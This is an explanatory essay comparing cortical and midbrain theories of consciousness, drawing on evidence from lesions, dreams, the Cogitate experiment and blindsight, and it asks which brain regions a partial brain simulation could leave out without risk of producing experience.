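# Cortical and subcortical theories of consciousness, and what a partial brain model could safely contain

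## What a partial brain model is, and where theories place experience

A partial brain model is a computer model of some regions of a brain, with the other regions left out or replaced by simple inputs. For example, a neuroscientist who wants to know how a mouse tells one pattern from another might simulate the neurons of its visual cortex, feed them a stream of numbers in place of signals from the eyes, and leave out the rest of the animal. Such models are common because simulating a whole brain takes a lot of computing power and few research questions require it.

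A system has experience, or is conscious, if there is something it is like to be that system, even if that feels neither good nor bad. Researchers disagree about which parts of the brain are needed for experience. Some propose the back of the cerebral cortex, others loops between the cortex and the thalamus, and others the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem. Whether a partial brain model could have experiences may therefore depend on which regions it includes.

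That matters to anyone who has to apply a rule against creating systems that might have experiences. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Jonathan Birch (2024) proposes a similar rule, under which companies would need a license if their work creates even a small risk of producing an artificial system that might realistically have pleasant or unpleasant feelings. He adds that emulations of animal brains could have feelings without displaying much intelligence. A complete and faithful emulation of a mouse brain would be an obvious case for a regulator to examine, and a simulation of one neuron would not. Most actual models lie between the two. To decide which of these to allow, the regulator needs to know which brain parts a model may contain.

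A cap on the number of neurons would be simpler but unreliable, because neuron count is a poor guide to whether a system has experiences. In *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, a paper on neural tissue grown from stem cells, Birch (2024) points out that a bee has only about a million neurons and may well have feelings. The human cerebellum, at the back and base of the brain, has 69 billion neurons to the cortex's 16 billion, yet there is strong evidence that it does not generate experience. People born without one have trouble controlling their movements, but on Birch's reading of the evidence their cognitive development can otherwise be normal. Behaviour is also a poor guide, because a simulated patch of visual cortex has no muscles or voice with which to express any experience it might have.

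### The parts of the brain

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the two cerebral hemispheres. In mammals, most of it is neocortex, which has six layers of neurons. The visual cortex lies at the very back, in the occipital lobe. The primary visual cortex receives signals that began in the eyes and passes them to other visual areas, which send signals back. The parietal lobe lies above and in front of the occipital lobe, and the temporal lobe lies along the side of the head. Researchers who place experience at the back of the brain call the cortex of these three lobes the posterior hot zone. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, carries out much of the brain's planning and control.

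The older structures beneath the cortex make up the subcortex. The thalamus, a pair of egg-shaped masses near the centre of the brain, relays signals from every sense except smell to the cortex and receives dense connections back from it. The brainstem runs from below the thalamus to the spinal cord. Its top part, the midbrain, among other things turns the eyes and head towards whatever draws attention. The rest, the pons and the medulla, maintains breathing and heartbeat. The reticular activating system, a network of neurons in the brainstem's core, wakes the cortex and keeps it awake. The cerebellum, behind the brainstem, helps coordinate movement.

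### Correlates of one experience and of experience in general

Researchers who look for experience in the brain usually look for its neural correlate, the smallest set of neural events and mechanisms that together suffice for a conscious experience. The definition specifies the smallest set because the whole brain trivially suffices.

A correlate may be specific to one content, such as seeing red or hearing a voice. To find it, experimenters keep the stimulus the same and compare trials on which a person perceives it with trials on which the person misses it. The correlate of experience in general is the activity that distinguishes having any experience from having none. Experimenters look for it by comparing wakefulness with dreamless sleep, anaesthesia or coma.

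Someone who loses colour vision after damage to the cortex still hears, tastes and sees shapes, so the damaged region was needed for colour but not for experience in general. A model of that region alone might still have some experience, because a region that experience can do without could be enough to produce some of its own.

Experimenters find neural correlates of consciousness in living, awake, otherwise intact brains, so a correlate is known to suffice for experience only within such a brain. These experiments don't show whether the same activity would suffice if everything around it were gone. Partial models raise that question, so cases of missing, damaged or disconnected brain tissue are more informative here than another scan of healthy volunteers.

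### Where the main accounts place experience

According to the posterior hot zone account, experience arises in the parietal, occipital and temporal cortex. On this view, the front of the brain contributes to reporting an experience and acting on it, but isn't needed for the experience itself. A model of the visual cortex contains part of the hot zone.

Its best-known rival among cortical theories is the global workspace theory, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has developed. According to Dehaene, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that many specialised processes can use it at once. He gives the prefrontal cortex a key role in that broadcast in humans. A model of only the visual areas would seem to lack the many processes that would receive the broadcast.

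Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory requires less. It locates visual experience in feedback between visual areas, where later stages send signals back to earlier ones. This may be the most awkward cortical theory for modellers, because models of the visual cortex often include feedback connections.

On the thalamocortical account, experience needs working loops between the thalamus and the cortex, so neither is enough alone. A model of cortex that received recorded thalamic signals and sent nothing back would have no such loop.

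The midbrain account conflicts with all of these. Its defenders, including Bjorn Merker, Jaak Panksepp and Mark Solms, hold that mechanisms at the top of the brainstem can sustain a basic form of experience without any cortex. They think the cortex may greatly enrich that experience but does not create it.

### Constitutive and enabling structures

A person whose brainstem has permanently stopped working has no experiences. Defenders of every account above can accept this, but they explain it differently.

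For midbrain theorists, the upper brainstem is constitutive, meaning that its activity is part of what experience consists in. Those who favour the cortex treat it as enabling, meaning that it only keeps the constitutive part running. Birch compares the reticular activating system, on this view, to a computer's "power cable", which makes it possible to run a program but doesn't run it. The status of the thalamus is also disputed. It is constitutive on the thalamocortical account, but someone who believed that the cortex alone is constitutive could regard the thalamus as a relay and a source of power.

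The distinction between enabling and constitutive structures hardly matters in a hospital, because a patient who loses either kind loses experience. It matters more to a programmer. The brainstem and thalamus normally supply the cortex's arousal drive, the input that keeps it in a waking pattern of activity, but a programmer can imitate that drive with a few lines of code that send background signals to the simulated neurons. On a cortical account, a cortical model with an imitated drive may have everything that experience requires, even though it has no brainstem. Leaving out an enabling structure therefore makes a model safe only if nothing else does that structure's job.

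### Birch's five positions

With so many theories, a regulator needs a way to decide which to take seriously. Birch offers one for sentience, a narrower term than experience that means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. He argues that the evidence leaves five positions open, and he orders them by how widespread each would make sentience among animals, starting with the least.

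- **R1.** Sentience requires mechanisms that only primates have, for example in the granular prefrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe that is greatly enlarged in primates.
- **R2.** Sentience requires mechanisms peculiar to the mammalian neocortex, so only mammals have it.
- **R3.** Mammals need the neocortex for sentience, but other animals can achieve it with brain structures that do comparable work, such as the pallium of birds.
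- **R4.** Even a mammal can be sentient without a neocortex, at least in a minimal form, through integrative mechanisms beneath the cortex in which the midbrain is crucial. Animals without backbones are not sentient.
- **R5.** The midbrain can support minimal sentience, as in R4, and so can other structures that do comparable work, such as the central complex of the insect brain.

Edmund Rolls, who ties experience to a sophisticated kind of thought, comes under R1. Theorists such as Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum come under R2 because they suspect that neocortical neurons, and perhaps especially the large pyramidal cells of layer 5, have special properties. Dehaene and Lamme come under R3 because they allow that other animals could carry out the relevant processing in different tissue. Merker, Panksepp and Solms are neutral between R4 and R5. Antonio Damasio has stressed both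 the midbrain and parts of the cortex, and Birch puts him roughly between R3 and R4.

None of the five positions mentions the thalamus. The thalamocortical account fits best under R2 or R3 because it makes the cortex necessary, but it also requires the thalamus. This omission is harmless for healthy mammals, which have both structures, but it matters for a model that contains only one of them, so the thalamocortical account needs separate treatment.

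Birch gives views outside the range no weight in practical decisions. At one end, he excludes the view that sentience requires language, because people who temporarily lose language after a brain injury can often vividly describe that period once they recover. At the other end, he excludes the view that a spinal cord could be sentient by itself. He thinks the evidence justifies setting such views aside when the stakes are serious, though he does not claim they are certainly false.

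Birch builds his concept of a sentience candidate from the five positions. A system qualifies if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore in policy, and if the evidence is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. Birch accepts that calling something a candidate is partly a value judgement, since someone has to decide what counts as irresponsible. If a system falls short but further research could plausibly make it a candidate, it may be what Birch calls an investigation priority.

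### Integrated information theory, and experience without feeling

Integrated information theory, a prominent theory developed by Giulio Tononi and his collaborators, does not fit neatly on the list. It ties experience to the degree to which the parts of a system causally affect one another as a whole. Birch follows other researchers in separating a weak version from a strong one. In the weak version, the correlate of experience in human brains is the posterior hot zone, whose high causal integration suits it to that role. Birch thinks this version has too little content to assign to any one position, though it has affinities with R2. In the strong version, any causally integrated system has some form of experience, so either a kidney organoid or its parts would have it. He considers this a fair topic for academic discussion but one without empirical support, and he declines to widen the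 range to include it.

That decision matters because a rule that named brain regions would be of little use if the strong version stayed on the list. On that version, integration counts wherever it occurs. Birch's stated reason for dismissing it is the lack of evidence, which applies equally to a rule about experience of any kind. That reason does not depend on his focus on sentience, or on the fact that Tononi's group has not yet offered a theory of good and bad feeling.

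Suppose a model of the visual cortex had a flickering experience of edges and colours, with nothing pleasant or unpleasant about it. It would not be sentient, so a rule against creating sentient systems would allow it, but a wider rule against creating any experience would not. R1 to R5 therefore cannot settle which models are permissible under the wider rule. They remain useful because most of the theories on the list began as theories of conscious experience in general. Lamme's feedback loops, for instance, are meant to explain seeing, and applying them to suffering requires a further argument.

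### Is there a consensus about the range?

Birch calls agreement on the range a "meta-consensus", a term from political science for agreement about which options are reasonable among people who disagree about which is right. He says everyone *should be able* to recognise the five positions as realistic, so he is proposing a meta-consensus at least as much as reporting one. Defenders of strong integrated information theory have an obvious reason to reject it, because it rules out their view.

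The journal *Animal Sentience* published Birch's summary of his framework, *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch 2025), and followed it in 2026 with some twenty commentaries. They include Daniel West's *Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus*, whose title casts doubt on the claim that such a consensus exists, and *Stepping toward the edge*, by Rony Hirschhorn, Niccolò Negro and Liad Mudrik. Farhan Lakhany argues that the framework cannot both stay neutral between theories and guide action. Birch counts biopsychism, the view that all living organisms are conscious, as a matter of reasonable disagreement, but then excludes plants and single-celled organisms by requiring evidence that biopsychists consider irrelevant. On Lakhany's argument, keeping the broad standard would make every living thing a candidate and give no guidance, while insisting on scientific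 evidence would mean taking a side. The journal's list of responses includes no reply from Birch.

Lakhany's dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who claims neutrality, but less so for someone who admits to having chosen which theories to consider. A regulator can say openly that only theories supported by evidence from brains are worth considering, and can then claim confidence about a model relative to that choice. The regulator cannot claim that this confidence is independent of theory.

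### A test for a safe omission

If one credible account is enough to make a system a candidate for experience, then ruling the system out requires that every credible account exclude it. Leaving a structure out of a partial brain model therefore justifies confidence that the model has no experience only if what remains is insufficient for experience on every such account.

The test starts by listing, for each account, the smallest sets of structures that would suffice for experience if that account were true. A model passes if it leaves out at least one structure from every set. The set might be the midbrain alone on the midbrain account, the thalamus and cortex together on the thalamocortical account, and the hot zone alone on the posterior account. No structure belongs to all three sets, so leaving out a single structure is not enough.

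Brain death is a medical example of the test. The law lets doctors remove organs from registered donors whose brainstem has irreversibly stopped working, and Birch notes that what remains in such a patient is insufficient for sentience on every position from R1 to R5. Loss of the brainstem is enough in these patients because the cortex cannot keep itself awake. The same reasoning does not apply to a model whose builders have imitated the arousal drive. Similarly, Birch would count an artificial equivalent of a brainstem in an organoid as a brainstem.

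The table applies the test to three imaginary models. Each has an imitated arousal drive wherever it needs one.

| Account | Posterior cortex only | Whole cortex and thalamus, no midbrain | Midbrain, no cortex or thalamus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior hot zone | Could suffice | Could suffice | Insufficient |
| Global workspace | Insufficient | Could suffice | Insufficient |
| Thalamocortical | Insufficient | Could suffice | Insufficient |
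| Midbrain | Insufficient | Insufficient | Could suffice |

Every column contains at least one "could suffice", so none of the three models passes. A modeller who trusted the midbrain account would think it safe to build an entire cortex without a midbrain, which is what the other theorists worry about. Birch notes the same reversal with organoids. In debates about animals, people who emphasise the midbrain tend to attribute sentience more widely than people who emphasise the cortex, but cortical theorists have more reason to worry about a clump of cortical tissue.

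The phrase "could suffice" is deliberately weak. None of these accounts includes a figure for how much of a region is enough, and neuroscientists have kept small samples of cortex alive for many years without anyone suggesting that they were sentient. A model of a few thousand cortical neurons may not be enough even on an account that favours the cortex, but the modeller would have to argue that separately, on the basis of quantity and organisation.

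When comparing brain parts, it is best to assume that a faithful simulation of a brain could share whatever experience the original has, although many philosophers and neuroscientists deny that a computer program could have experiences. Under this assumption, a partial model's safety depends entirely on what it leaves out. If the assumption is false, every model is safe, whichever regions it includes.

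## The posterior cortex and the test against the global workspace

In the table above, a model of the posterior cortex fails only under the posterior hot zone account. If that account were wrong, modellers could simulate the visual, parietal and temporal areas with much less concern, though feedback between visual areas would still be a worry under Lamme's theory. How much caution these models need therefore depends largely on the strength of the evidence for the hot zone, and on whether rival theories are right to give the front of the cortex a central role.

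### Damage, stimulation and unreported perception

Christof Koch, Giulio Tononi and others who favour the hot zone point to people who lost much of their frontal cortex and remained conscious. Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017), in *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front or in the Back ...?*, describe Patient A, a man whose surgeons had removed most of both frontal lobes. He once toured a neurological institute with a group that included two eminent neurologists, and neither noticed anything odd about him for more than an hour. Another patient's IQ rose after surgeons removed nearly all of his prefrontal cortex to treat his epilepsy.

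Comparable damage to both sides of the back of the cortex is extremely rare, so the evidence there is less direct. Among people with head injuries who were still in a vegetative state (awake but showing no sign of awareness) after a year, 98% had damage to the rear of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres. The fibres in that part connect large areas of the posterior cortex. About half of the patients in a vegetative state after an injury had frontal damage early on, but that damage did not predict who would recover. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a blow violent enough to tear the corpus callosum may also injure the thalamus or the brainstem.

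Smaller injuries that take away a single kind of experience, such as colour, also lie mostly at the back of the cortex. Similarly, when surgeons stimulate the back of the cortex with electrodes, the current makes patients see flashes or motion, or disrupts their perception of faces. Stimulating the front mostly changes nothing that patients can describe, although stimulating the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the hemispheres, has occasionally produced intrusive thoughts or a will to persevere.

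The frontal activity in brain scans that once seemed to link consciousness to the front of the brain may come from the act of reporting. When people press a button to report that they have seen something, a broad network of frontal and parietal areas becomes more active than when they miss it, but pressing the button also requires a decision and a movement. To avoid the need for a report, experimenters have shown a different image to each eye, so that perception alternates between the two, and inferred what people were seeing from their eye movements and pupils. Without the button presses, the remaining differences in activity were in occipital and parietal areas.

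### Waking people from dreams

Comparing waking with dreamless sleep has a similar problem, since a sleeper differs from a waking person in far more than experience. Researchers can avoid this by comparing dreaming with dreamless sleep within the same sleep stage, as Siclari, Baird and colleagues (2017) did in three experiments in *The neural correlates of dreaming*. They recorded sleepers' brain activity through 256 electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and woke them repeatedly through the night. Each time, the participants reported that they had been dreaming, had been dreaming but could not recall what about, or had been experiencing nothing.

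The first experiment involved 233 awakenings of 32 people, and the second involved 815 awakenings of seven people trained in reporting dreams. Slow waves of one to four cycles per second were weaker in a parietal and occipital region before people reported dreaming than before they reported no experience. These waves arise when cortical neurons repeatedly fall silent together, which disrupts communication between areas. The difference appeared in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, which people associate with vivid dreams, and in other sleep stages. It also appeared when people had forgotten the dream's content, so it does not simply reflect how well they remembered.

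In the third experiment, a computer program monitored the same region in seven new sleepers and triggered an awakening when activity crossed a threshold. After the researchers discarded faulty recordings, 62 awakenings remained. The program was right in 33 of the 36 cases where it predicted a dream and 21 of the 26 where it predicted no experience, an overall accuracy of 87%. It made these predictions during non-REM sleep, when slow waves dominate much of the cortex, including the front.

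In the same study, dreams with faces came with more activity in the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain that responds to faces in waking life. But the more thought-like a dream was, the more active the frontal cortex was, which fits the hot zone account less well. Perhaps people see and hear in dreams using the hot zone, and need regions further forward to reason.

Other sleep researchers have questioned both the interpretation and the finding. In The Scientist's *Scientists Identify More Precise Neural Correlates of Dreaming*, Robert Stickgold accepted that the region is involved in dreaming but thought it went too far to say that consciousness depends on it. He compared this to explaining a signature by the thumb and index finger and leaving out the brain. *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*, a commentary on the study, lists several partial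 replications and one failed replication. In the failed one, Wong and colleagues used the same awakening method with blinded analyses and found no significant EEG difference. In support of the finding, Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues (2024), in *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, found a similar activation of posterior cortex before episodes of sleepwalking and related behaviour that people remembered experiencing.

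The 87% figure is impressive for a real-time prediction, but it rests on seven people. *A dream EEG and mentation database* covers a much larger sample, with 2,643 awakenings of 505 people, and its compilers could predict from the EEG whether a sleeper would report an experience. But the database accepts recordings from as few as two electrodes, so this result is better evidence that the EEG reveals dreaming than that the back of the cortex produces it.

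### From integrated information to the back of the brain

Tononi's integrated information theory gives him a reason to expect experience at the back of the cortex. The theory measures a system's integration by phi, which is how much more the system's parts constrain its past and future together than separately.

Two switches, A and B, can illustrate the idea. Each can be on or off, and at every tick each takes the position the other had one tick earlier. If A is now on and B is off, then A must have been off and B on. The pair's present state therefore identifies one of four possible past states, which is two bits of information. If the connections are cut and each switch receives random signals instead, A's position no longer gives any information about its own past position, and the same is true of B. The integrated information is the amount the whole gives beyond its separated parts, which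 is 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

If each switch instead copies its own last position, the pair's current state still identifies one of four possible past states. But each switch now provides one bit on its own, so separating them loses no information, and the integrated information is 2 − 2 = 0. Under the theory, the switches are therefore two separate systems.

The real formula also counts how the present constrains the future, and it compares the whole with the division that makes the least difference. A one-way chain, in which A influences B but B never influences A, scores zero. Among overlapping groups of units, only the group with the highest phi has an experience. Finding that group takes an enormous amount of calculation, since there are more than 500,000 ways to split just 20 units in two. Nobody has calculated phi for a brain.

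Tononi and his colleagues therefore argue for the posterior cortex from its wiring. Neurons there form dense, grid-like networks with many connections in both directions, which should give a high phi. The cerebellum has more neurons, but they form modules that hardly interact, so its phi should be low. This estimate is plausible but much less secure than a calculation.

One can also accept the hot zone without accepting integrated information theory. The evidence from surgery, stimulation and dreams does not depend on phi, and Lamme places visual experience in posterior areas for different reasons. Tononi could also keep phi and locate consciousness elsewhere if the evidence required it. A regulator who follows Birch in setting aside the strong version of the theory therefore still has to take the hot zone seriously. Someone who accepts only the anatomical claim may worry more about simulations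 than Tononi does, because Tononi's theory applies to a computer's hardware and not to the program it runs.

### The case for the frontal cortex

In global workspace theory, the broadcast that makes information conscious depends on ignition, a sudden amplification of that information. The neurons responsible have long-range connections and lie in higher sensory areas, the parietal cortex and especially the prefrontal cortex.

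Higher-order theorists, such as Hakwan Lau, also tend to favour the prefrontal cortex, but for a different reason. They hold that we consciously see a red apple only if the brain also represents, or at least points to, the visual cortex's representation of the apple. Some think that the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of the experience. Others think that the content stays in the visual cortex and the prefrontal cortex makes it conscious.

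Odegaard, Knight and Lau (2017) replied to the hot zone's defenders in *Should a Few Null Findings Falsify Prefrontal Theories of Conscious Perception?*, published in the same issue of the *Journal of Neuroscience* as Boly's article. They reject three claims: that prefrontal damage leaves subjective perception unaffected, that prefrontal activity does not reflect what a person perceives, and that the prefrontal cortex is involved only because experimenters ask for reports. They argue that these claims seem convincing only if one focuses on studies with methods too insensitive to detect the effects.

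Researchers disagree partly about what counts as an effect of damage. When an image appears for 16 milliseconds and is followed by another, people with frontal injuries need the first image to be slightly stronger to see it. Defenders of prefrontal theories can treat this as a deficit in conscious vision. Boly and colleagues take it to mean that the frontal cortex adjusts experience without being part of it, because the patients still see the images. Their reading seems better supported for experience in general. If experience depended on the prefrontal cortex, losing most of that cortex should do more than raise a threshold, unless the remaining tissue can take over.

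The defenders of the frontal cortex have a stronger case on reports. Electrodes in monkeys' brains have picked up prefrontal signals that track perception even when the animals report nothing, and scans and scalp recordings can easily miss such signals. *Symposium on Michel and Morales, "Minority Reports"* discusses a related defence of prefrontal theories by the philosophers Matthias Michel and Jorge Morales against the argument that experiments with reports should not count. Removing the report also creates problems, because people who have nothing to do may pay less attention and see less, and they may still think about what they see.

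### The Cogitate experiment

By 2017 each side could explain away much of the other's evidence. A group of researchers called the Cogitate consortium therefore asked leading proponents of integrated information theory and the global workspace theory to agree in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against their theories. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions ...*, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

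*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Nature*. All 256 participants did the same task while researchers recorded their brain activity with one of three methods. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), used with 120 people, shows changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain but is slow. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), used with 102, picks up magnetic fields outside the head and is fast but less precise about location. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. These electrodes are fast and precise but cover only the places where doctors put them.

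The participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each category had 20 examples, shown from the front, the left or the right for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block, participants watched for two rare targets. When the targets were a particular face and a particular object, for instance, the letters and shapes were irrelevant. Every image was easy to see, including the irrelevant ones, so the researchers could study how the brain represents an experience that a person is plainly having but has no reason to report.

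The two camps registered predictions on three matters:

| Matter | Integrated information theorists | Workspace theorists |
|---|---|---|
| Where the brain represents what a person sees | Mostly in posterior cortex, with nothing further to gain from prefrontal signals | In prefrontal cortex as well |
| How the representation lasts | Posterior activity continues for as long as the image does | Prefrontal cortex ignites briefly when the image appears and again when it disappears |
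| Which areas synchronise | Early and higher visual areas, throughout the experience | Higher visual areas and prefrontal cortex, briefly |

To see what each brain area represents, the researchers trained software to guess what a person was looking at from the area's activity. With data from the implanted electrodes, the software told faces from objects with over 95% accuracy using posterior activity and about 70% using prefrontal activity, where chance is 50%. These results were compatible with both theories. But the participants could also see which way a face was turned, and the software could read this from the posterior cortex but hardly at all from the prefrontal cortex. Only MEG gave a prefrontal result above chance, by two percentage points, and that signal may have leaked from the back of the brain. Adding prefrontal data to posterior data did not improve the guesses.

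The workspace theorists' clearest failed prediction was that the workspace would ignite again when an image disappeared. They expected this because a screen going blank is an obvious change in what a person sees. Of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, 123 responded when an image appeared, but in the main analysis none showed the predicted responses to both its appearance and its disappearance. The method could detect this pattern, since it found it at ten electrodes in the visual cortex. A looser search found one prefrontal electrode with two responses, both earlier than predicted.

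Integrated information theory predicted duration better, since some posterior activity lasted as long as the image. But only 25 of 657 posterior electrodes showed such activity, and only eight of the 53 that responded specifically to faces. Information about which way a face was turned also faded after half a second, although the face could stay in view for another second.

Their most serious failure concerned synchrony. If connections within the posterior cortex determine an experience, early and higher visual areas should stay synchronised while it lasts. The researchers found only brief synchrony at low frequencies, most of which they could attribute to the areas' separate responses to the image. The link to the prefrontal cortex that workspace theorists predicted did not appear on the registered measure either, but it did appear on an exploratory measure, which tracks whether two areas'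 signals grow and shrink together.

### How the two camps and others read the result

Leaders of both camps, including Dehaene, Koch and Tononi, co-authored the article, and each camp wrote its own interpretation. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and asked readers to weigh the evidence for themselves. Their criteria were also lenient, because a theory could avoid failing if a predicted effect appeared for one feature of an image, such as its category, even if it did not appear for others.

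Integrated information theorists can reply that the test of synchrony was weak, because only 12 of the implanted electrodes in that analysis were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Workspace theorists can cite the exploratory result. They can also object that every image was visible, so the design can't separate activity that makes an image conscious from activity that would have occurred anyway. This objection is fair, but it explains away the successful predictions about the posterior cortex better than it explains the absence of the prefrontal response that workspace theorists had predicted.

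*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, an outside assessment, agrees that neither central prediction survived intact and finds the more important lesson in the measurements. Other theorists share several of the predictions. If the prefrontal cortex does not represent which way a face is turned, that also counts against higher-order theorists who think it supplies the content of vision, but not against those who think it only points to content elsewhere. Evidence for the posterior cortex supports Lamme's theory as much as Tononi's. We learn more from the experiment about locations in the brain than about which theory is true, and the locations matter most for partial brain models.

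Further tests are under way in mice and non-human primates, in which researchers can record single neurons from many more places than in humans. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) set out the plan in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories ...*.

### What electrodes inside the brain have shown

*Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* reviews 37 studies with implanted electrodes from 2001 to 2025. In most of them, patients looked at images so faint or brief that they saw them only some of the time. The earliest responses in the visual cortex occurred whether or not a patient saw the image. Later responses in higher visual areas, from roughly 150 to 200 milliseconds onwards, were stronger when the patient did see it. Prefrontal responses were stronger too, but in nearly all these studies the patients had to report what they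 saw.

One experiment that dealt with this problem favours the back of the brain. Stockart and colleagues recorded from 29 patients who looked at faint faces. They trained software to tell seen faces from missed ones while the patients pressed a button, and then applied it when the patients only looked. The software could still tell stronger faces from weaker ones using activity in the visual cortex on the underside of the brain, but not using parietal or frontal activity. The reviewers, who include members of that team, warn against reading too much into the failure. In another patient, single neurons in the parietal cortex responded to vibrations without any report, and larger electrodes might have missed these responses.

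Activity in higher visual areas may also only prepare for an experience. Jaan Aru and colleagues made blurred pictures easier to see in two ways, by making them clearer or by showing patients the originals beforehand. Patients reported seeing more pictures in both cases, but only the clearer pictures changed activity in higher visual areas. If the experience arose in those areas, we would expect both methods to change their activity, unless seeing the originals only made patients more willing to say they saw a picture.

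Recordings from the thalamus further complicate the contest between the theories. In five patients, Fang and colleagues found that the inner parts of the thalamus responded early to images the patients saw, and that activity then flowed from there to the prefrontal cortex, not the reverse. The thalamus may therefore help determine what becomes conscious, in addition to relaying signals and keeping the cortex awake. Researchers do not yet know whether it is also part of the experience.

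### Which part of the cortex to leave out

If the hot zone view is right, leaving out the frontal lobes doesn't make a model any safer. Patient A's case is close to a natural test of this, and he went on having experiences. The modeller would have to leave out the posterior areas instead. A model of the frontal cortex alone would be fairly safe, though the thought-like dreams and the effects of stimulating the cingulate cortex leave some doubt. Those effects occurred in people who still had a posterior cortex, so they don't show that frontal tissue could produce a thought by itself.

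If the workspace view is right, a model of the visual cortex alone is safe, because nothing in it would receive a broadcast. A model of the entire posterior cortex is harder to judge than the table suggests. Workspace theorists count parietal and higher sensory areas as part of the workspace, so the model is safe only if the workspace cannot function without its prefrontal part. The modeller must also make sure that no added code does the broadcasting, because these theorists care about the broadcast, whatever carries it out.

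The Cogitate results make it riskier to rely on leaving out the prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues point out that theorists can keep the core of a theory and change their minds about where the brain implements it. Suppose workspace theorists decide that the broadcast of visual detail happens further back, because the prefrontal cortex carries so little of it. A posterior model they had considered harmless would then contain the broadcast mechanism they were worried about.

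No result of this experiment could have shown that a posterior model is safe, because every participant also had a frontal cortex, a thalamus and a brainstem. The experiment tested only predictions about the cortex, so it did not test the midbrain account. Merker or Solms could accept all its findings and still argue that the cortex determines what people see, while the midbrain determines whether they experience anything.

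## Blindsight and the role of primary visual cortex

Most signals from the eyes to the cortex go first to the primary visual cortex, or V1. People who lose part of V1 say they can no longer see in the matching part of the visual field, so normal sight depends on it. But cutting the optic nerves also blinds people, and hardly anyone thinks the optic nerves produce visual experience. V1 may likewise only pass signals to the areas that produce visual experience, or it may be one of those areas. If it only passes signals on, a model of V1 alone should be about as harmless as a model of the retina.

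### What people with blindsight can do

Some people with damage to V1 can respond to things they say they can't see, an ability researchers call blindsight. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* recounts early experiments in which Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues asked a patient known as DB to guess where a light had flashed in his blind area. His eye movements matched the light's position only weakly, but he could point to it well, especially when it was large. He could also tell an X from an O far more often than he would have by chance.

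People with blindsight usually say no when asked whether they see anything, so researchers use forced-choice tests, in which "nothing" is not an allowed answer. For example, a shape appears in one of two short intervals, and the patient has to say which. Guessing would give a score of about 50%, so a much higher score means the patient's brain is using information about the shape.

The best-studied patient, GY, lost almost all of the V1 in his left hemisphere after a traffic accident at the age of eight. Each hemisphere handles the opposite half of the visual field, so he became blind on his right, apart from a small area at the centre of his gaze. *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips, 2021) reviews decades of tests on him. In some conditions, GY can tell which way something is moving almost every time. When Robert Kentridge and colleagues flashed a black circle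 in places he knew in advance, GY correctly identified the interval in which it appeared in up to 98% of trials, though he reported being aware of it in only about two-thirds of them.

The gap is wider in a test that Michel and Lau (2021) consider especially important in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* Persaud and colleagues showed GY weaker images on his good side so that he did equally well on both sides. He reported awareness in 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his answers for the blind side, but his high bets there were less reliable indicators of correct answers.

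### Routes around V1

Most fibres from the eyes lead to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a part of the thalamus that passes their signals to V1. Others lead to the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that helps turn the eyes towards a target. The colliculus sends signals to the pulvinar, another part of the thalamus, which connects to higher visual areas. Some neurons in the lateral geniculate nucleus also bypass V1 and connect directly to area MT (also called V5), which specialises in motion.

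Experiments on monkeys suggest that both routes matter. Schmid and colleagues found that monkeys with V1 damage could no longer detect images in the affected part of their visual field when a drug silenced the lateral geniculate nucleus. When Kinoshita and colleagues blocked the connection from the colliculus to the pulvinar in monkeys with V1 damage, the monkeys became worse at looking towards targets. In some people, surviving patches of V1 may explain the remaining vision, but according to *From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception*, several patients have blindsight without any working V1 in the affected hemisphere.

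Both routes lead back to the cortex, so GY isn't seeing with the midbrain alone, whether or not he has any experience on his blind side.

### Crick and Koch's case against V1

In 1995, Francis Crick and Christof Koch argued that we are not directly aware of activity in V1. They proposed that visual awareness exists to give the brain's planning areas the best current interpretation of a scene. Those areas lie at the front of the cortex, so the neurons that produce awareness should connect to them directly. In macaques, V1 has no direct connections to the frontal cortex. Crick and Koch concluded that V1, like the retina, is necessary for normal sight but is not part of the neural correlate of visual awareness.

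This argument relies on a link between awareness and the front of the brain, but Koch's later work makes that link hard to defend. If people can have experiences without their frontal lobes, as the hot zone's defenders claim, then V1's lack of a direct connection to those lobes doesn't rule out a role for V1 in awareness. A better reason to doubt that role is that V1 contains information people can't normally access. For instance, many of its neurons respond to only one eye, yet people usually can't tell which eye a faint flash reached.

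Recordings during binocular rivalry give more direct evidence. In binocular rivalry, each eye receives a different image and what people see alternates between the two. David Leopold and Nikos Logothetis trained monkeys to report which pattern they saw and recorded from individual neurons. In V1 and the neighbouring area V2, the firing of only about 18% of neurons changed with the monkeys' reports. The share was about 38% in area V4 and 43% in MT. In later recordings from the inferotemporal cortex, a higher area that responds to objects, it was about 90%.

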